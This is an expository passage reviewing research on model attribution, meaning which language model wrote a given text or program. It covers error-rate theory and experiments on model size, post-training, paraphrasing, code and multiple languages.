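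Human writing also varies between groups, so a model's output may be close to one group's writing and far from another's. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied on predictability, and the original essays were more predictable than the edited versions. Other researchers later built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test for graduate school applicants, and found near-perfect accuracy and no such bias.

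A more capable model can probably imitate a particular person or group better when prompted or trained to do so. Its default style might therefore stay easy to recognise even as its best imitations get closer to their targets, a change that averages miss.

### How separation translates into text length

The marker-word example in the previous section added up log-likelihood ratios for three words. Adding them up for every token shows how the amount of text an attributor needs depends on how similar the two models are. Suppose that on A's texts the log-likelihood ratio averages 0.02 nats per token in A's favour (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The average would be about this large if, at every token, B chose evenly between two words and A chose them 60 to 40.

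Over n tokens the sum has a mean of μ = 0.02n. If it is roughly normal, its variance must be about 2μ. This is because B's probability divided by A's must average exactly 1 over A's texts, and a normal sum meets that condition only when its variance is twice its mean. The attributor makes a mistake when the sum falls below zero, which happens with probability

error = Φ(−μ/√(2μ)) = Φ(−√(μ/2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 100 tokens the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is also 2, so zero is one standard deviation below the mean and the error is about 16%. At 400 tokens the mean is 8 and the standard deviation 4, so zero is two standard deviations away and the error is 2.3%.

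| Tokens | Error at 0.02 nats per token | Error at 0.01 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 24% |
| 200 | 7.9% | 16% |
| 400 | 2.3% | 7.9% |
| 800 | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Halving the ratio doubles the text needed for any given error. For small differences, the ratio is roughly proportional to the square of the distance, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the text needed, which is consistent with the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues. For example, a 55-to-45 preference is half as far from an even choice as a 60-to-40 one (0.05 against 0.1), but its ratio is only a quarter as large, at 0.005 nats.

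If models do grow more alike, attribution won't necessarily fail suddenly. In this example, an 800-token article would still be easy to attribute after the separation had halved, while the attribution of a 100-token post, already doubtful, would become less certain. These results assume an ideal attributor that knows both models' exact probabilities, including the effect of the prompt. Real attributors use approximations and do worse.

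### Guaranteed error rates

Radvand and colleagues prove guarantees that do not depend on a normal sum. Their method needs no training. It computes a text's average surprisal under each candidate and chooses the candidate with the lowest. They divide the candidates into two sets, for example 𝒜 for models that an employer forbids and ℬ for those it approves. When the separation s between models is small, the probability of wrongly blaming a forbidden model for a text of N tokens is at most

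2|𝒜| exp(−Ns² / (4c² ln²(1/p))) + 2 exp(−Ns² / (4c² ln² K))

where |𝒜| is the number of forbidden models, s is the least average separation in nats per token, p is the smallest nonzero probability that a model gives any token, K is the size of the vocabulary and c is about 8.2. The bound on the opposite mistake has |ℬ| in place of |𝒜|. Both errors shrink exponentially with length. No test can do better than that in general, as Radvand and colleagues also prove: for some pairs of models, the two error rates always add up to at least ½ exp(−ND), where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per token.

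The guarantee is very cautious. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a separation of one nat, the second term alone falls to 1% only after about 187,000 tokens, the length of a long novel. A variant that caps the surprisal of any single token at 6.9 nats is more useful. Its bound on the same mistake is

|𝒜| exp(−Ns² / 95.4)

which gives 1% at 440 tokens and 0.1% at 660, for one candidate on each side and a separation of one nat. Radvand and colleagues describe one nat as typical of the gap between human and machine text, and two similar models may be much closer. At 0.02 nats the formula requires 1.1 million tokens for an error of 1%, compared with about 540 in the normal example. The guarantee has to cover cases where single tokens swing the score wildly, while in the normal example the swings shrink along with the separation.

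In practice the method did far better than its guarantees. Radvand and colleagues had four models continue news articles and Wikipedia passages to 300 tokens: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Falcon (7 billion) and Qwen (32 billion). The test wrongly attributed text to a model at most 2% of the time. It missed 14% of Llama 3's news texts and 10% of its Wikipedia texts, but at most 4% of any other model's, and none from Qwen, the largest. Being closely related to another candidate seems to have mattered more than size, although four models are too few to settle the question.

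The method also needs each candidate's token probabilities, which some companies do not release. An investigator can estimate them by sampling, but Radvand and colleagues used up to 1,000 draws per token position, or up to 200,000 for a 200-token text. Even 1,000 draws were sometimes too few. When they tested whether Qwen or a human had written Wikipedia-style text, they caught 52% of Qwen's texts with exact probabilities and 24% with 1,000 draws, both at a 1% false-positive rate.

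### More candidates

As models have become more capable, they have also become more numerous, and the two changes affect attribution differently. In the capped bound, the number of candidates multiplies the error, so relatively few extra tokens can offset an increase in candidates. Going from one forbidden model to a hundred raises the text length required for a 1% error from 440 tokens to about 880, if every new model is as distinct as the first. With only two models, halving the separation between them raises the requirement from 440 tokens to about 1,760.

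*Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Using a framework from the theory of language learning, it treats a model as the set of texts it can produce. An investigator sees an endless stream of a model's outputs, in which every possible output eventually appears, and must settle on the right model after seeing finitely many. This can be impossible if there are infinitely many candidates. For example, one candidate might be able to write any string of x's, while each of the others can only write strings up to some maximum length, with no limit on how large that maximum can be. Any strings the investigator has seen so far could then have come from the first model or from one with a high enough maximum. If there are finitely many candidates and no two can produce exactly the same texts, the investigator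 always identifies the right one eventually.

Cebrian and colleagues then consider models that assign probabilities to strings, and find that even two candidates can be impossible for an investigator to tell apart. Their two models can both produce every string of x's, but one produces strings of odd length half the time and the other five-sixths of the time. An adversary chooses the order in which strings appear, so it can hide this difference completely.

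That is a strong assumption. Cebrian and colleagues call their setting the most favourable for defenders because the data never run out, but it removes the frequencies on which nearly every attribution method relies. They concede that random samples would reveal the difference over time. The total variation distance between their two models is 1/3, and twenty random strings are enough to tell them apart about 95% of the time. The adversary is somewhat realistic, since a propagandist can generate many texts and publish only those that suit. But this selection takes effort, and it has to hide every pattern that an investigator might measure.

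Their estimate of the number of candidates rests on another strong assumption, because it counts possible models, most of which do not exist. They took 359 models and 112 datasets recorded by January 2025 and counted every openly available model once on its own and once for each dataset on which someone could train it further. The total passed 30,000 and was doubling about every six months. Allowing up to three datasets per model raised it to nearly ten million. An attacker could build one of these models in secret, but an investigator who only needs to identify its family does not have to distinguish it from other models in that family.

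The computation is also less demanding than the count suggests. Cebrian and colleagues put the combined size of all known models at 22 trillion parameters, up from 13 billion in 2019. At one operation per parameter per token, the Frontier supercomputer would take 1.3 seconds to score a text of 100,000 tokens under every model. Real models need more operations, and running 30,000 variants of similar average size would take nearly two minutes, but both are practical for a single important case. Scoring ten thousand such texts a day would take 3.6 hours, and scoring everything that Americans generate in a year would take about 200 years. The argument therefore rules out checking all text against all models, which few investigators need to do. A more basic obstacle is that outsiders cannot run closed models.

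Adding candidate models makes attribution much harder when the new models are near-copies of existing ones, because the separation between them falls towards zero and no realistic length of text can compensate. This can happen at any level of capability. It would be practically impossible to identify the exact source among a thousand almost identical variants of one weak model, but three very capable models that produce distinctly different text would still be easy to tell apart.

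## Are larger models harder to identify in controlled tests?

The theory allows capable models to write either distinctly or alike, so only experiments can show how size affects identification in practice. These experiments usually give models of different sizes the same prompts and test one method on all of their answers. The first ones used models that are tiny by today's standards, and they showed that a model's text can be hard to detect as machine-written without being hard to attribute to that model.

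### The first comparisons

Uchendu, Le and colleagues, in *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (2020), gave eight generators the headlines of 1,066 news articles, mostly about politics. They tested detection, which meant telling each generator's articles from the journalists' originals, and then attribution, which meant identifying which of the eight generators, or the journalists, had produced an article. They ran five neural networks on both tests. For GPT-2, the networks' F-scores averaged 0.59 in detection and 0.77 in attribution. For Grover, a model built to write political news, the averages were 0.92 and 0.52. GPT-2's text was therefore harder to detect than Grover's but easier to attribute.

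Model size explained little of this. CTRL had 1.6 billion parameters, twice as many as GPT-2, but it was among the easiest generators to identify in both tests. Many of the older models had obvious giveaways. For example, XLM's sentences averaged 111 words, and CTRL's articles averaged 530 words, compared with 199 for GPT-2.

*TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to nineteen generators and about 200,000 articles. The generator that was hardest to tell from human writers was a Facebook model with 749 million parameters, on which five detectors had an average F-score of 0.49. GPT-3 was the second hardest at 0.55, although it was more than 230 times as large. XLNet-large was the easiest at 0.87, which the researchers blamed on a padding technique that spoils its text. Paid human readers judging single articles were right only 53.5% of the time.

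These comparisons mix size with everything else that differed between the laboratories' models. A fairer test needs several sizes from each family.

### Forty-three models from 124 million to 70 billion parameters

Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2024), in *From Text to Source*, ran such a test on open models released up to 2023. They prompted each model with the first ten words of web pages and generated up to 256 more tokens, with the same settings throughout. After discarding repetitive or very short outputs, they kept 800 texts per model for training and 200 for testing. For each model, they trained an encoder to distinguish its texts from human ones, then tested that detector on texts from every other model to see how well it works on a generator it was not trained on.

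Detection was generally harder for larger generators. The table gives the AUROC for some of the models (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| Generator | Parameters | Detector trained on the smallest GPT-2 | Average of all 43 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama 1 | 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Llama 1 | 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Llama 1 | 30 billion | 0.90 | 0.93 |
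| Llama 1 | 65 billion | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| OPT | 66 billion | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The decline within the Llama family is steady, but OPT's largest model stayed at 0.95 despite having slightly more parameters than the largest Llama. Antoun and colleagues suggest that Llama and GPT-2 are harder to detect than other models of their size because they model language better, which brings their text closer to human writing. If so, greater size makes a model harder to detect only to the extent that it makes the model's text more like human writing.

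Much of the decline also came from a mismatch between training and test. The detector trained on GPT-2 scored 0.87 on the largest Llama 1, but a detector trained on that Llama's own texts scored 0.94. With detectors trained on each generator's own texts, the gap between the smallest GPT-2 and the largest Llama 1 shrank from eleven points to four. The remaining four points are a modest loss for a model more than five hundred times as large, but they fit the assumption of Sadasivan and colleagues that better models imitate people more closely, at least for base models. Style made a far bigger difference, as the average score fell to 0.67 on a separate collection of texts written in academic, teaching and encyclopedic styles to mislead detectors.

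Antoun and colleagues then tested attribution. They give inconsistent counts of the candidates: they state a total of 55 models, plan for 51 classes (50 models and human writing) and report results for 44 classes. The figure to use is 44, because their table of errors has 44 labels, 43 for models and one for human writing. The classifier's F-score was 17.7%, while uniform guessing would be right about 2.3% of the time.

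That score is low mainly because the list included many models from the same families, such as seven sizes of OPT and seven of Pythia. Most errors were between models of one family, usually neighbouring sizes. The classifier also confused GPT-2 with Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another company but shares GPT-2's architecture and some of the same kind of training data. Human writing was the easiest source to recognise. When the classifier had to identify only the family, with twelve classes including human writing, the F-score rose to 37%.

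A further test provides good evidence that large models as a group wrote differently from small ones, but it does not show that individual large models are easier to tell apart. Antoun and colleagues sorted the models into six size ranges and trained a classifier to name the range. It correctly placed 60% of texts from models above 50 billion parameters, but only 19% of texts from models below one billion. They concluded that larger models are misclassified less often. This is true of the ranges, but mistaking the largest Llama for the largest OPT did not count as an error. The top range also had only 3,200 training texts, against 12,000 for models of 5 to 10 billion parameters, so it probably contained fewer models and less variety.

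Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights with less precision, a compression called quantisation, to make it cheaper to run. A classifier distinguished quantised Llama models from the originals with 54.5% accuracy, close to chance.

### Five chat services and four sizes of Qwen

The attribution score of Antoun and colleagues is weak evidence about the assistants that people use, because none of the 43 labels is a chat version. Sun and colleagues tested assistants directly, collecting answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 to the same prompts. They trained their classifier on 10,000 texts per model, far more than Antoun and colleagues used. It identified the correct model for 97.1% of new answers, where chance was 20%. In tests with only two models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to 99.9% for Gemini and DeepSeek.

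The same method scored 96.3% on four small open assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The classifier identified the five services slightly more often, even though they were much more capable and there was one more candidate to choose from. This small difference means little, because the companies, the number of candidates and the sampling rules also differed between the groups. But if capability made assistants much harder to attribute, the classifier should have scored clearly lower on the five services.

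Sun and colleagues also checked whether the classifier depended on superficial differences. Accuracy fell only to 93.0% when they told the four small assistants to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when the instruction was to use plain text without lists or bold type. Classifiers trained on answers to one collection of prompts were still 88% to 99% accurate on answers to other collections, including real users' conversations.

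Distinguishing sizes within one family was harder. Accuracy was 59.8% across the four sizes of Qwen2.5, where chance is 25%. Accuracy for pairs of sizes, where chance is 50%, was as follows:

| | 14 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 77.0% | 81.2% | 83.4% |
| 14 billion | | 63.1% | 85.5% |
| 32 billion | | | 84.8% |

The ratio of the model sizes does not explain these figures. The steps from 14 to 32 billion parameters and from 32 to 72 billion both slightly more than double the model's size, but the first pair was nearly inseparable and the second was fairly easy to separate. The largest model stood out most from the others in its family. One family can't establish a rule, but these results don't support the idea that models become harder to tell apart as they grow.

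Rewriting the texts reduced accuracy less than one might expect. Sun and colleagues had another model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrase each answer, translate it into Chinese or summarise it in a paragraph. They then trained and tested new classifiers on the rewritten versions.

| | Five chat services | Four small assistants | Their four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
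| Translated | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

A translation into Chinese keeps none of the original English words, so the classifier must have relied on what the models included and how they organised it. Summaries remove most of that information and reduce accuracy far more, although all three scores stay well above chance. Because the classifier was trained on rewritten text, it could learn what each model's answers look like after this particular rewriter has rewritten them, an advantage that an investigator would often lack.

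### What post-training does to the fingerprint

Sun and colleagues also tested the four small assistants' base models. Their classifier identified 87.3% of the base models' texts, nine percentage points fewer than for the assistants. This suggests that post-training adds differences between the models.

The results for individual pairs make this reading more precise.

| Pair | Base models | Assistants |
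|---|---|---|
| Llama and Qwen | 81.7% | 97.8% |
| Qwen and Mistral | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Llama and Mistral | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| Gemma and Llama | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Gemma and Qwen | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Gemma and Mistral | 98.4% | 99.9% |

Llama and Qwen were hard to tell apart before post-training and easy to tell apart after it. The two produced half of the texts in the four-way test, so confusing them 18.3% of the time would account for about nine of the 12.7 percentage points of error. Post-training made little difference to the other pairs, partly because their base models were already easy to separate.

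The comparison is also confounded by differences in prompts and sampling. The assistants answered instructions from a collection of dialogues, while the base models continued passages from web pages. The assistants always chose the most probable next token, while the base models drew tokens at random with a penalty for repetition. Random draws add variation that can hide a model's habits, and continuing a web page leaves less room for a model's own style than answering a question does. Either difference could produce part of the gap. The same problem applies to the 96.8% accuracy in telling Qwen's base and assistant versions apart, if those texts came from the same two sets of prompts.

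Formatting also accounts for some of this. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with a placeholder and kept only features such as headings, bold type and bullet points, the classifier identified 77.7% of the assistants' texts but only 38.5% of the base models' texts, with chance at 25%. Each assistant has learned its own way of formatting answers, whereas base models mostly write plain text.

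The size of the gap also depends on the attributor. BERT, an encoder from 2018, reached 91.5% on the assistants and only 66.0% on the base models, a gap of more than 25 points. With the newest encoder in the comparison, the gap was nine points. The base models did have fingerprints, but BERT was worse at detecting them, so an experiment with BERT alone would have made the base models seem much more alike than they are.

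Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues avoid the problem of mismatched prompts. In the first, they trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. Accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. In the second, they made two copies of one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, and trained one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's. The classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

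So post-training can erase or create differences between two models, depending on the examples used. Companies that write their own examples and set their own standards for a good answer will tend to produce distinct assistants. If they trained on the same examples, their assistants could become hard to tell apart at any size.

Antoun and colleagues' results for chat models fit this account. Detectors trained on text from chat models worked well on other chat models but poorly on base models, so the chat models must share traits that base models lack. Sun and colleagues show that assistants can share such traits and still differ enough for a classifier to identify each one.

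### Swapping in a larger version

In use, an attributor will often have to classify text from a model of a size that was not in its training data. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tested this case in *OpenTuringBench*. They had seven open models, with 3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters, write news articles from HuffPost headlines, and added the human originals as an eighth class. Methods that reduce a text to a few statistics from a scoring model had attribution F-scores of at most 0.34, while five trained encoders scored between 0.986 and 0.997. La Cava and Tagarelli's OTBDetector, which uses contrastive training and assigns a text to the source whose average embedding is nearest, tied for the best score.

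They then replaced the articles by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with articles by versions of those models with about 70 billion parameters, without retraining anything. An answer counted as correct if it named the smaller version of the same model. OTBDetector's score fell from 0.997 to 0.995, and the scores of three of the other trained encoders fell by between 0.005 and 0.013.

These averages understate how hard the test was, because only two of the eight classes had changed. If all the new errors fell on those two, OTBDetector would have lost a little under one point on them, and the worst of the other three methods would have lost about five. Both losses are still small for a roughly ninefold increase in size.

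DeTeCtive, the fifth trained encoder, was the exception. Its score fell from 0.997 to 0.742, roughly what a method would score if it missed every text from the two enlarged models and got everything else right. But its reported precision, the share of its attributions to each source that were correct, stayed at 0.990. With eight classes of equal size, a method that gets a quarter of its answers wrong cannot have an average precision that high, so the low score may come from how the researchers scored its answers.

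Sun and colleagues could tell the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen apart 83.4% of the time. The success of the other encoders is consistent with this result, because La Cava and Tagarelli did not test whether a model's size could be identified. Two sizes of Qwen can differ from each other and still be much more similar to each other than either is to Llama or Mistral, which would make the family easier to identify than the size.

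Other changes to the texts did much more damage than size. The table gives OTBDetector's F-score after each one, again without retraining.

| Test texts | F-score |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 0.997 |
| Larger versions of Llama and Qwen | 0.995 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.983 |
| Each model rewrites its own article | 0.871 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.838 |
| Each model revises a human article | 0.286 |
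| Each model continues a human article | 0.148 |

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable token. La Cava and Tagarelli generated the original articles at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model choose its most probable token almost every time and exaggerates its usual patterns. The near-perfect scores therefore apply to unusually predictable text. At a temperature of 1.0, even the best method, DeTeCtive, reached only 0.886.

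The last two rows are close to the 0.125 that guessing would give. But when a model revises a journalist's article, many of the journalist's words may survive, so it is debatable whether "Llama" is the correct label. In the separate detection test, one encoder that was almost perfect on the original articles labelled only 13% of the revised ones as machine-written. Many of the attribution errors were probably "human" labels, which are at least partly correct.

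### Size then and capability now

For base models, these experiments support a modest version of the claim that larger models are harder to detect, but they do not show that larger models are harder to attribute. The low score among 43 models mostly reflects how many related models were on the list. The largest Qwen was the easiest to separate from other Qwen models, and most attributors trained on small versions still recognised the large ones.

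The most direct test would compare attribution among the small versions of several model families with attribution among their large versions, keeping the prompts, settings and amount of training text the same. None of these studies did this. La Cava and Tagarelli came closest, but they enlarged only two of their seven models and trained only on the small versions. Modarres and colleagues cite the family and size differences that Antoun and colleagues found, but still describe it as unclear how attribution changes as the candidates become more similar.

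Even a clear result about model size would be hard to apply to the most capable models of 2026, because parameter count is a poor measure of ability across model families. The performance gap between Llama and OPT at about 65 billion parameters suggests this was already true in 2023, and the measure became worse over time. Llama 3.1 8B has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the original GPT-3 but does better on standard tests.

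The more serious difficulty is that the trend for Llama 1 may not continue in current assistants, which owe much of their ability to post-training. Post-training need not bring a model's writing closer to a person's. Tests on current models are a better guide. Desai and colleagues, for example, tested 34 models that eleven developers released between September 2024 and October 2026. Such tests also have to allow for version shift, the attributor's unfamiliarity with newer versions, which Ko and colleagues measured separately.

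## Which features of a text reveal its source, and do they survive editing?

The translation test by Sun and colleagues showed that a fingerprint is more than a set of favourite English words. To find out which features of a text carry it, Modarres and colleagues gave the same 799 prompts, most of them open-ended, to one model from each of eight families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT). They measured four aspects of the answers, then edited the answers step by step to see which aspects still revealed the source. Random guessing would identify the right model 12.5% of the time. The eight models include Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 but none of the most capable models of 2026, so the experiment is better evidence of which features carry a fingerprint than of how strong fingerprints are in the best models.

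### Layout, style, word choice and meaning

Layout covers 25 measurements, such as the length of an answer, its headings, lists and punctuation, and how often it repeats phrases. Style covers the variety of the vocabulary, the share of function words and the order of parts of speech. Word choice is measured by a table of up to 10,000 weighted frequencies for words, pairs of neighbouring words and strings of three to five characters. Meaning is represented by an embedding of 1,536 numbers from an OpenAI model, which places texts about similar things close together. A logistic regression was trained to identify the source from each kind of signal, and from all four combined. The test prompts did not appear in its training data.

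The explanations that Desai and colleagues collected from frontier models give several examples. In layout, GPT drops the comma before "and" in a list, and Claude puts spaces around its dashes. In word choice, Gemini gives the invented people in its news articles the same few common names. Claude's opinion pieces grant an opposing point before countering it, a habit that could survive a complete change of wording.

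There were two kinds of edits. The first removed surface features, starting with up to 15 words from each end of an answer, where stock openings and closings tend to appear, then headings, bullets and bold type, and finally capitals, punctuation and emojis. The second was a full paraphrase by GPT-4o mini, which was told to change the wording and sentence structure throughout but keep every fact, name and example. The last row of the table combines the two.

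| Text | Layout | Style | Word choice | Meaning | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Ends cut | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased in full | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
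| Paraphrased, then stripped | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Word choice alone identifies the source nearly as well as all four signals together, and it holds up much better than layout when formatting is stripped. That advantage over layout is partly because of the test's design, since stripping deletes exactly what the layout measurements count but leaves every word in the body of the answer in place. Paraphrasing favours layout instead, because the paraphraser had to keep the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists, so layout lost only four points compared with twelve for word choice.

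Even so, after both edits, word choice identifies the source 54% of the time and layout only 23%. This is probably because layout consists of a few conspicuous habits that a single command can delete, while word choice consists of thousands of slight preferences. In the earlier marker-word calculation, each word added a little to the total, so losing half the markers would weaken the evidence without erasing it. A faithful paraphrase also has to keep the original model's names, numbers and examples, so some of what is listed in the table as word choice is a choice of content.

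Stripping lowers the combined classifier's score by 14.4 points, paraphrasing lowers it by 9.5, and doing both lowers it by 25.5, slightly more than the sum. The two edits seem to remove largely separate evidence, so an editor who wants to hide a source has to do both. Another editor may lower the score more than GPT-4o mini did, and an attributor that wasn't trained on edited text may perform worse, as OTBDetector did when each model rewrote its own article.

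### How much freedom the task leaves

Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three of the four prompt sets and tested it on the fourth, which contained forty prompts for each of five tasks. It named the right model for 95% of the answers that gave advice or argued a case, 88% of the stories and 85% of the explanations. Accuracy was 39% when the models had to combine supplied notes into one text and 36% when they had to rewrite a supplied passage. In those two tasks, the user's material determines most of the content and much of the wording.

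The losses varied widely between models. On the supplied notes, the classifier recognised all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's texts and 36 of Llama 4 Maverick's, but only six of GPT-4.1's. Claude's count would also be high if the classifier had labelled most texts as Claude's, so these counts don't prove that Claude's fingerprint is stronger.

Much of the fingerprint in the constrained tasks was hidden because the embedding of a rewritten passage mostly reflects its topic, which is the same for every model. Modarres and colleagues averaged the eight models' embeddings for each prompt and subtracted that average from each one, leaving only how each model differed from the others. This raised the embeddings' accuracy from 30% to 49% on rewriting and from 26% to 53% on the supplied notes. The method requires the original prompt and an answer to it from every candidate model. Someone testing an online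 service can get these, but someone who finds an anonymous text usually cannot.

Detection is also harder when a model edits human text instead of generating its own. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared model-generated text with human text that models had edited. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it spread its words more evenly. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than the human originals, and its entropy was lower. People often use assistants to polish their own drafts, so high scores on open-ended answers overstate how much of the text in circulation anyone could trace.

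Short texts are hard to attribute, for the reasons given in the theory section. Modarres and colleagues tested excerpts from answers of at least 400 words, after paraphrasing and stripping. Accuracy was about 22% with fifty words from the beginning or middle, about 27% with fifty from the end, and about 50% with the full answer. Stripping had already removed the last fifteen words, so stock farewells alone don't explain the higher accuracy for endings.

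### How close can two models be?

The Llama comparisons mentioned earlier, which scored 61% and 66% where chance is 50%, are two of six pairs. The most distinct pair, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, reached 72%. After paraphrasing and stripping, all six fell to between 55% and 60%, so editing removes almost all evidence of which Llama wrote a text. Small gaps between pairs mean little, because the 66% pair scored 66.4% in the main results but 63.8% in the detailed results, on the same unedited texts.

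Other families were often easier to resolve:

| Pair | Accuracy with all four signals |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | 62% |
| Two releases of DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) and Mistral Small 3.2 | 94% |

The commercial GPT and Claude pairs were easier to separate than the small Qwen models, the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models left fainter traces. This pattern is only suggestive, because the pairs also differ in age, size and training.

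Distilled students remained distinguishable from their teachers. Accuracy was 75% for Llama 3.1 8B and its student Minitron 4B, 78% for Gemma 2 27B and 2B, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo 12B and its student Minitron 8B. The Mistral result may have little to do with style. Layout measurements alone still separated that pair 98% of the time after stripping, when they captured little except length and repetition. Their accuracy fell to 73% after paraphrasing, so the student may have repeated itself in a way that the paraphraser removed. A student that is easy to tell from its teacher can still resemble that teacher more than it resembles any other model.

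For the finest comparison, Modarres and colleagues made the variants themselves. They trained LoRA updates for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 worked mathematics problems at a time, then added the learned change ΔW to the original weights W₀ at different strengths:

W = W₀ + α ΔW, with α between 0 and 1

All variants then answered the ordinary prompts. Word choice distinguished the adapted Llamas from the original 60% of the time on average, and the adapted Qwens 70% of the time, so a little training on mathematics changed how the models wrote about other things. Accuracy between one strength and the next was only 52% for Llama and 57% for Qwen. If a developer changed a model in many small steps, each step could therefore be nearly undetectable in the text even as the total change became detectable. An investigator would need to keep old samples to compare with new text in order to notice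 the total change.

### Computer code

In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) found strong fingerprints in C programs, even though the language fixes the grammar and the program has to work. They had eight models write 4,000 programs each and trained an encoder built for code to identify which model wrote each one. When choosing among five models from different companies, it was right 95.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It also separated GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy. The 4,000 tasks came from 300 templates and varied in details such as the size of an array, so the training data may have included near-copies of test tasks, which would have made the test easier.

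Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, avoided that problem by testing on 228 programming problems that were absent from the training data. DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solved each problem in C, Go, Java and Python, once with explanatory comments and once without. Their method, DCAN, resembles the subtraction of average embeddings but learns what to subtract, so it doesn't need the other models' answers when it judges a new program. An encoder turns the program into an embedding h, and a small network estimates the part c that depends only on the problem. A classifier then names the source from the remainder:

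s = h − c

Training rewards correctly identifying the source model from s, the part of the embedding left after subtracting c, and pushes c to be similar across different models' solutions to the same problem. On Java programs without comments, c alone identified the source 24.9% of the time, almost exactly chance, so it contained hardly any usable trace of the model. Subtracting c helped little, since accuracy was 93.2% with s and 92.7% with the full embedding.

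Across the four languages, DCAN was 92.7% accurate without comments and 98.4% with them. It could use differences in both naming and commenting. Claude preferred long, descriptive variable names, DeepSeek and Qwen more often joined words with underscores in Java, against Java convention, and ChatGPT wrote the fewest comments. Comments matter most when the attributor has not been trained on the programming language. After training on C, Go and Java, DCAN identified the source of 69.7% of Python programs without comments and 93.5% of those with them, because a model writes its comments in much the same English whatever the programming language.

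Solutions to easy problems were often harder to attribute than solutions to difficult ones. In mathematics and logic, accuracy was 85% on easy problems and 90% on hard ones. Guo, Yang and colleagues suggest that an easy problem has one standard solution that every model has learned, while a hard one requires choosing between approaches. If so, models that take on larger programming tasks may leave more evidence of their identity, even if their style on simple tasks changes.

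The number of candidate models may be the practical limit on attribution. *AICD Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for machine-written code, uses model families as labels because identifying individual models becomes impractical as their number grows. The result for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o shows that code from two closely related versions can be distinguishable, but an investigator needs samples from both to tell them apart.

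### Other languages

La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) tested attributors on news articles in 18 languages, written by human journalists and seven older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, in *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*. The best attributors had an F-score of 0.93 after training on all 18 languages. After training on only one language, the best scores across all languages were 0.68 when that language was Russian, 0.56 when it was Spanish and 0.43 when it was English. La Cava and colleagues suggest that attributors have to learn deeper patterns from Russian than from English because Russian has rich word endings.

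For the attributors trained on one language, most of the drop came from languages missing from their training data, and little came from having about an eighteenth as much text. On Russian articles, the best one trained only on Russian scored 0.88, against 0.92 for the best one trained on everything. Modarres and colleagues found the same weakness with newer models. When they trained on one of English, Persian and Chinese and tested on another, the combined signals gave accuracies of 20% to 39%, excluding word choice, which cannot carry over between scripts.

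Within a single language, text was harder to attribute in English than in some other languages. The best attributors of La Cava and colleagues scored 0.91 on English and 0.97 on Slovak, and a weaker one scored 0.65 and 0.93. They suspect that models write their most fluent English in similar ways and differ more in languages they know less well. This comparison bears directly on capability because the models stay the same and only their command of the language changes. But the evidence is mixed. Chinese had the lowest score, at 0.85 to 0.87 for the two best methods, even though these older models were not at their most fluent in it. In the experiment by Modarres and colleagues, accuracy on unedited answers was 81% in English, 84% in Chinese and 86% in Persian. These differences fit the idea but are small.

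### Can a model write unlike itself?

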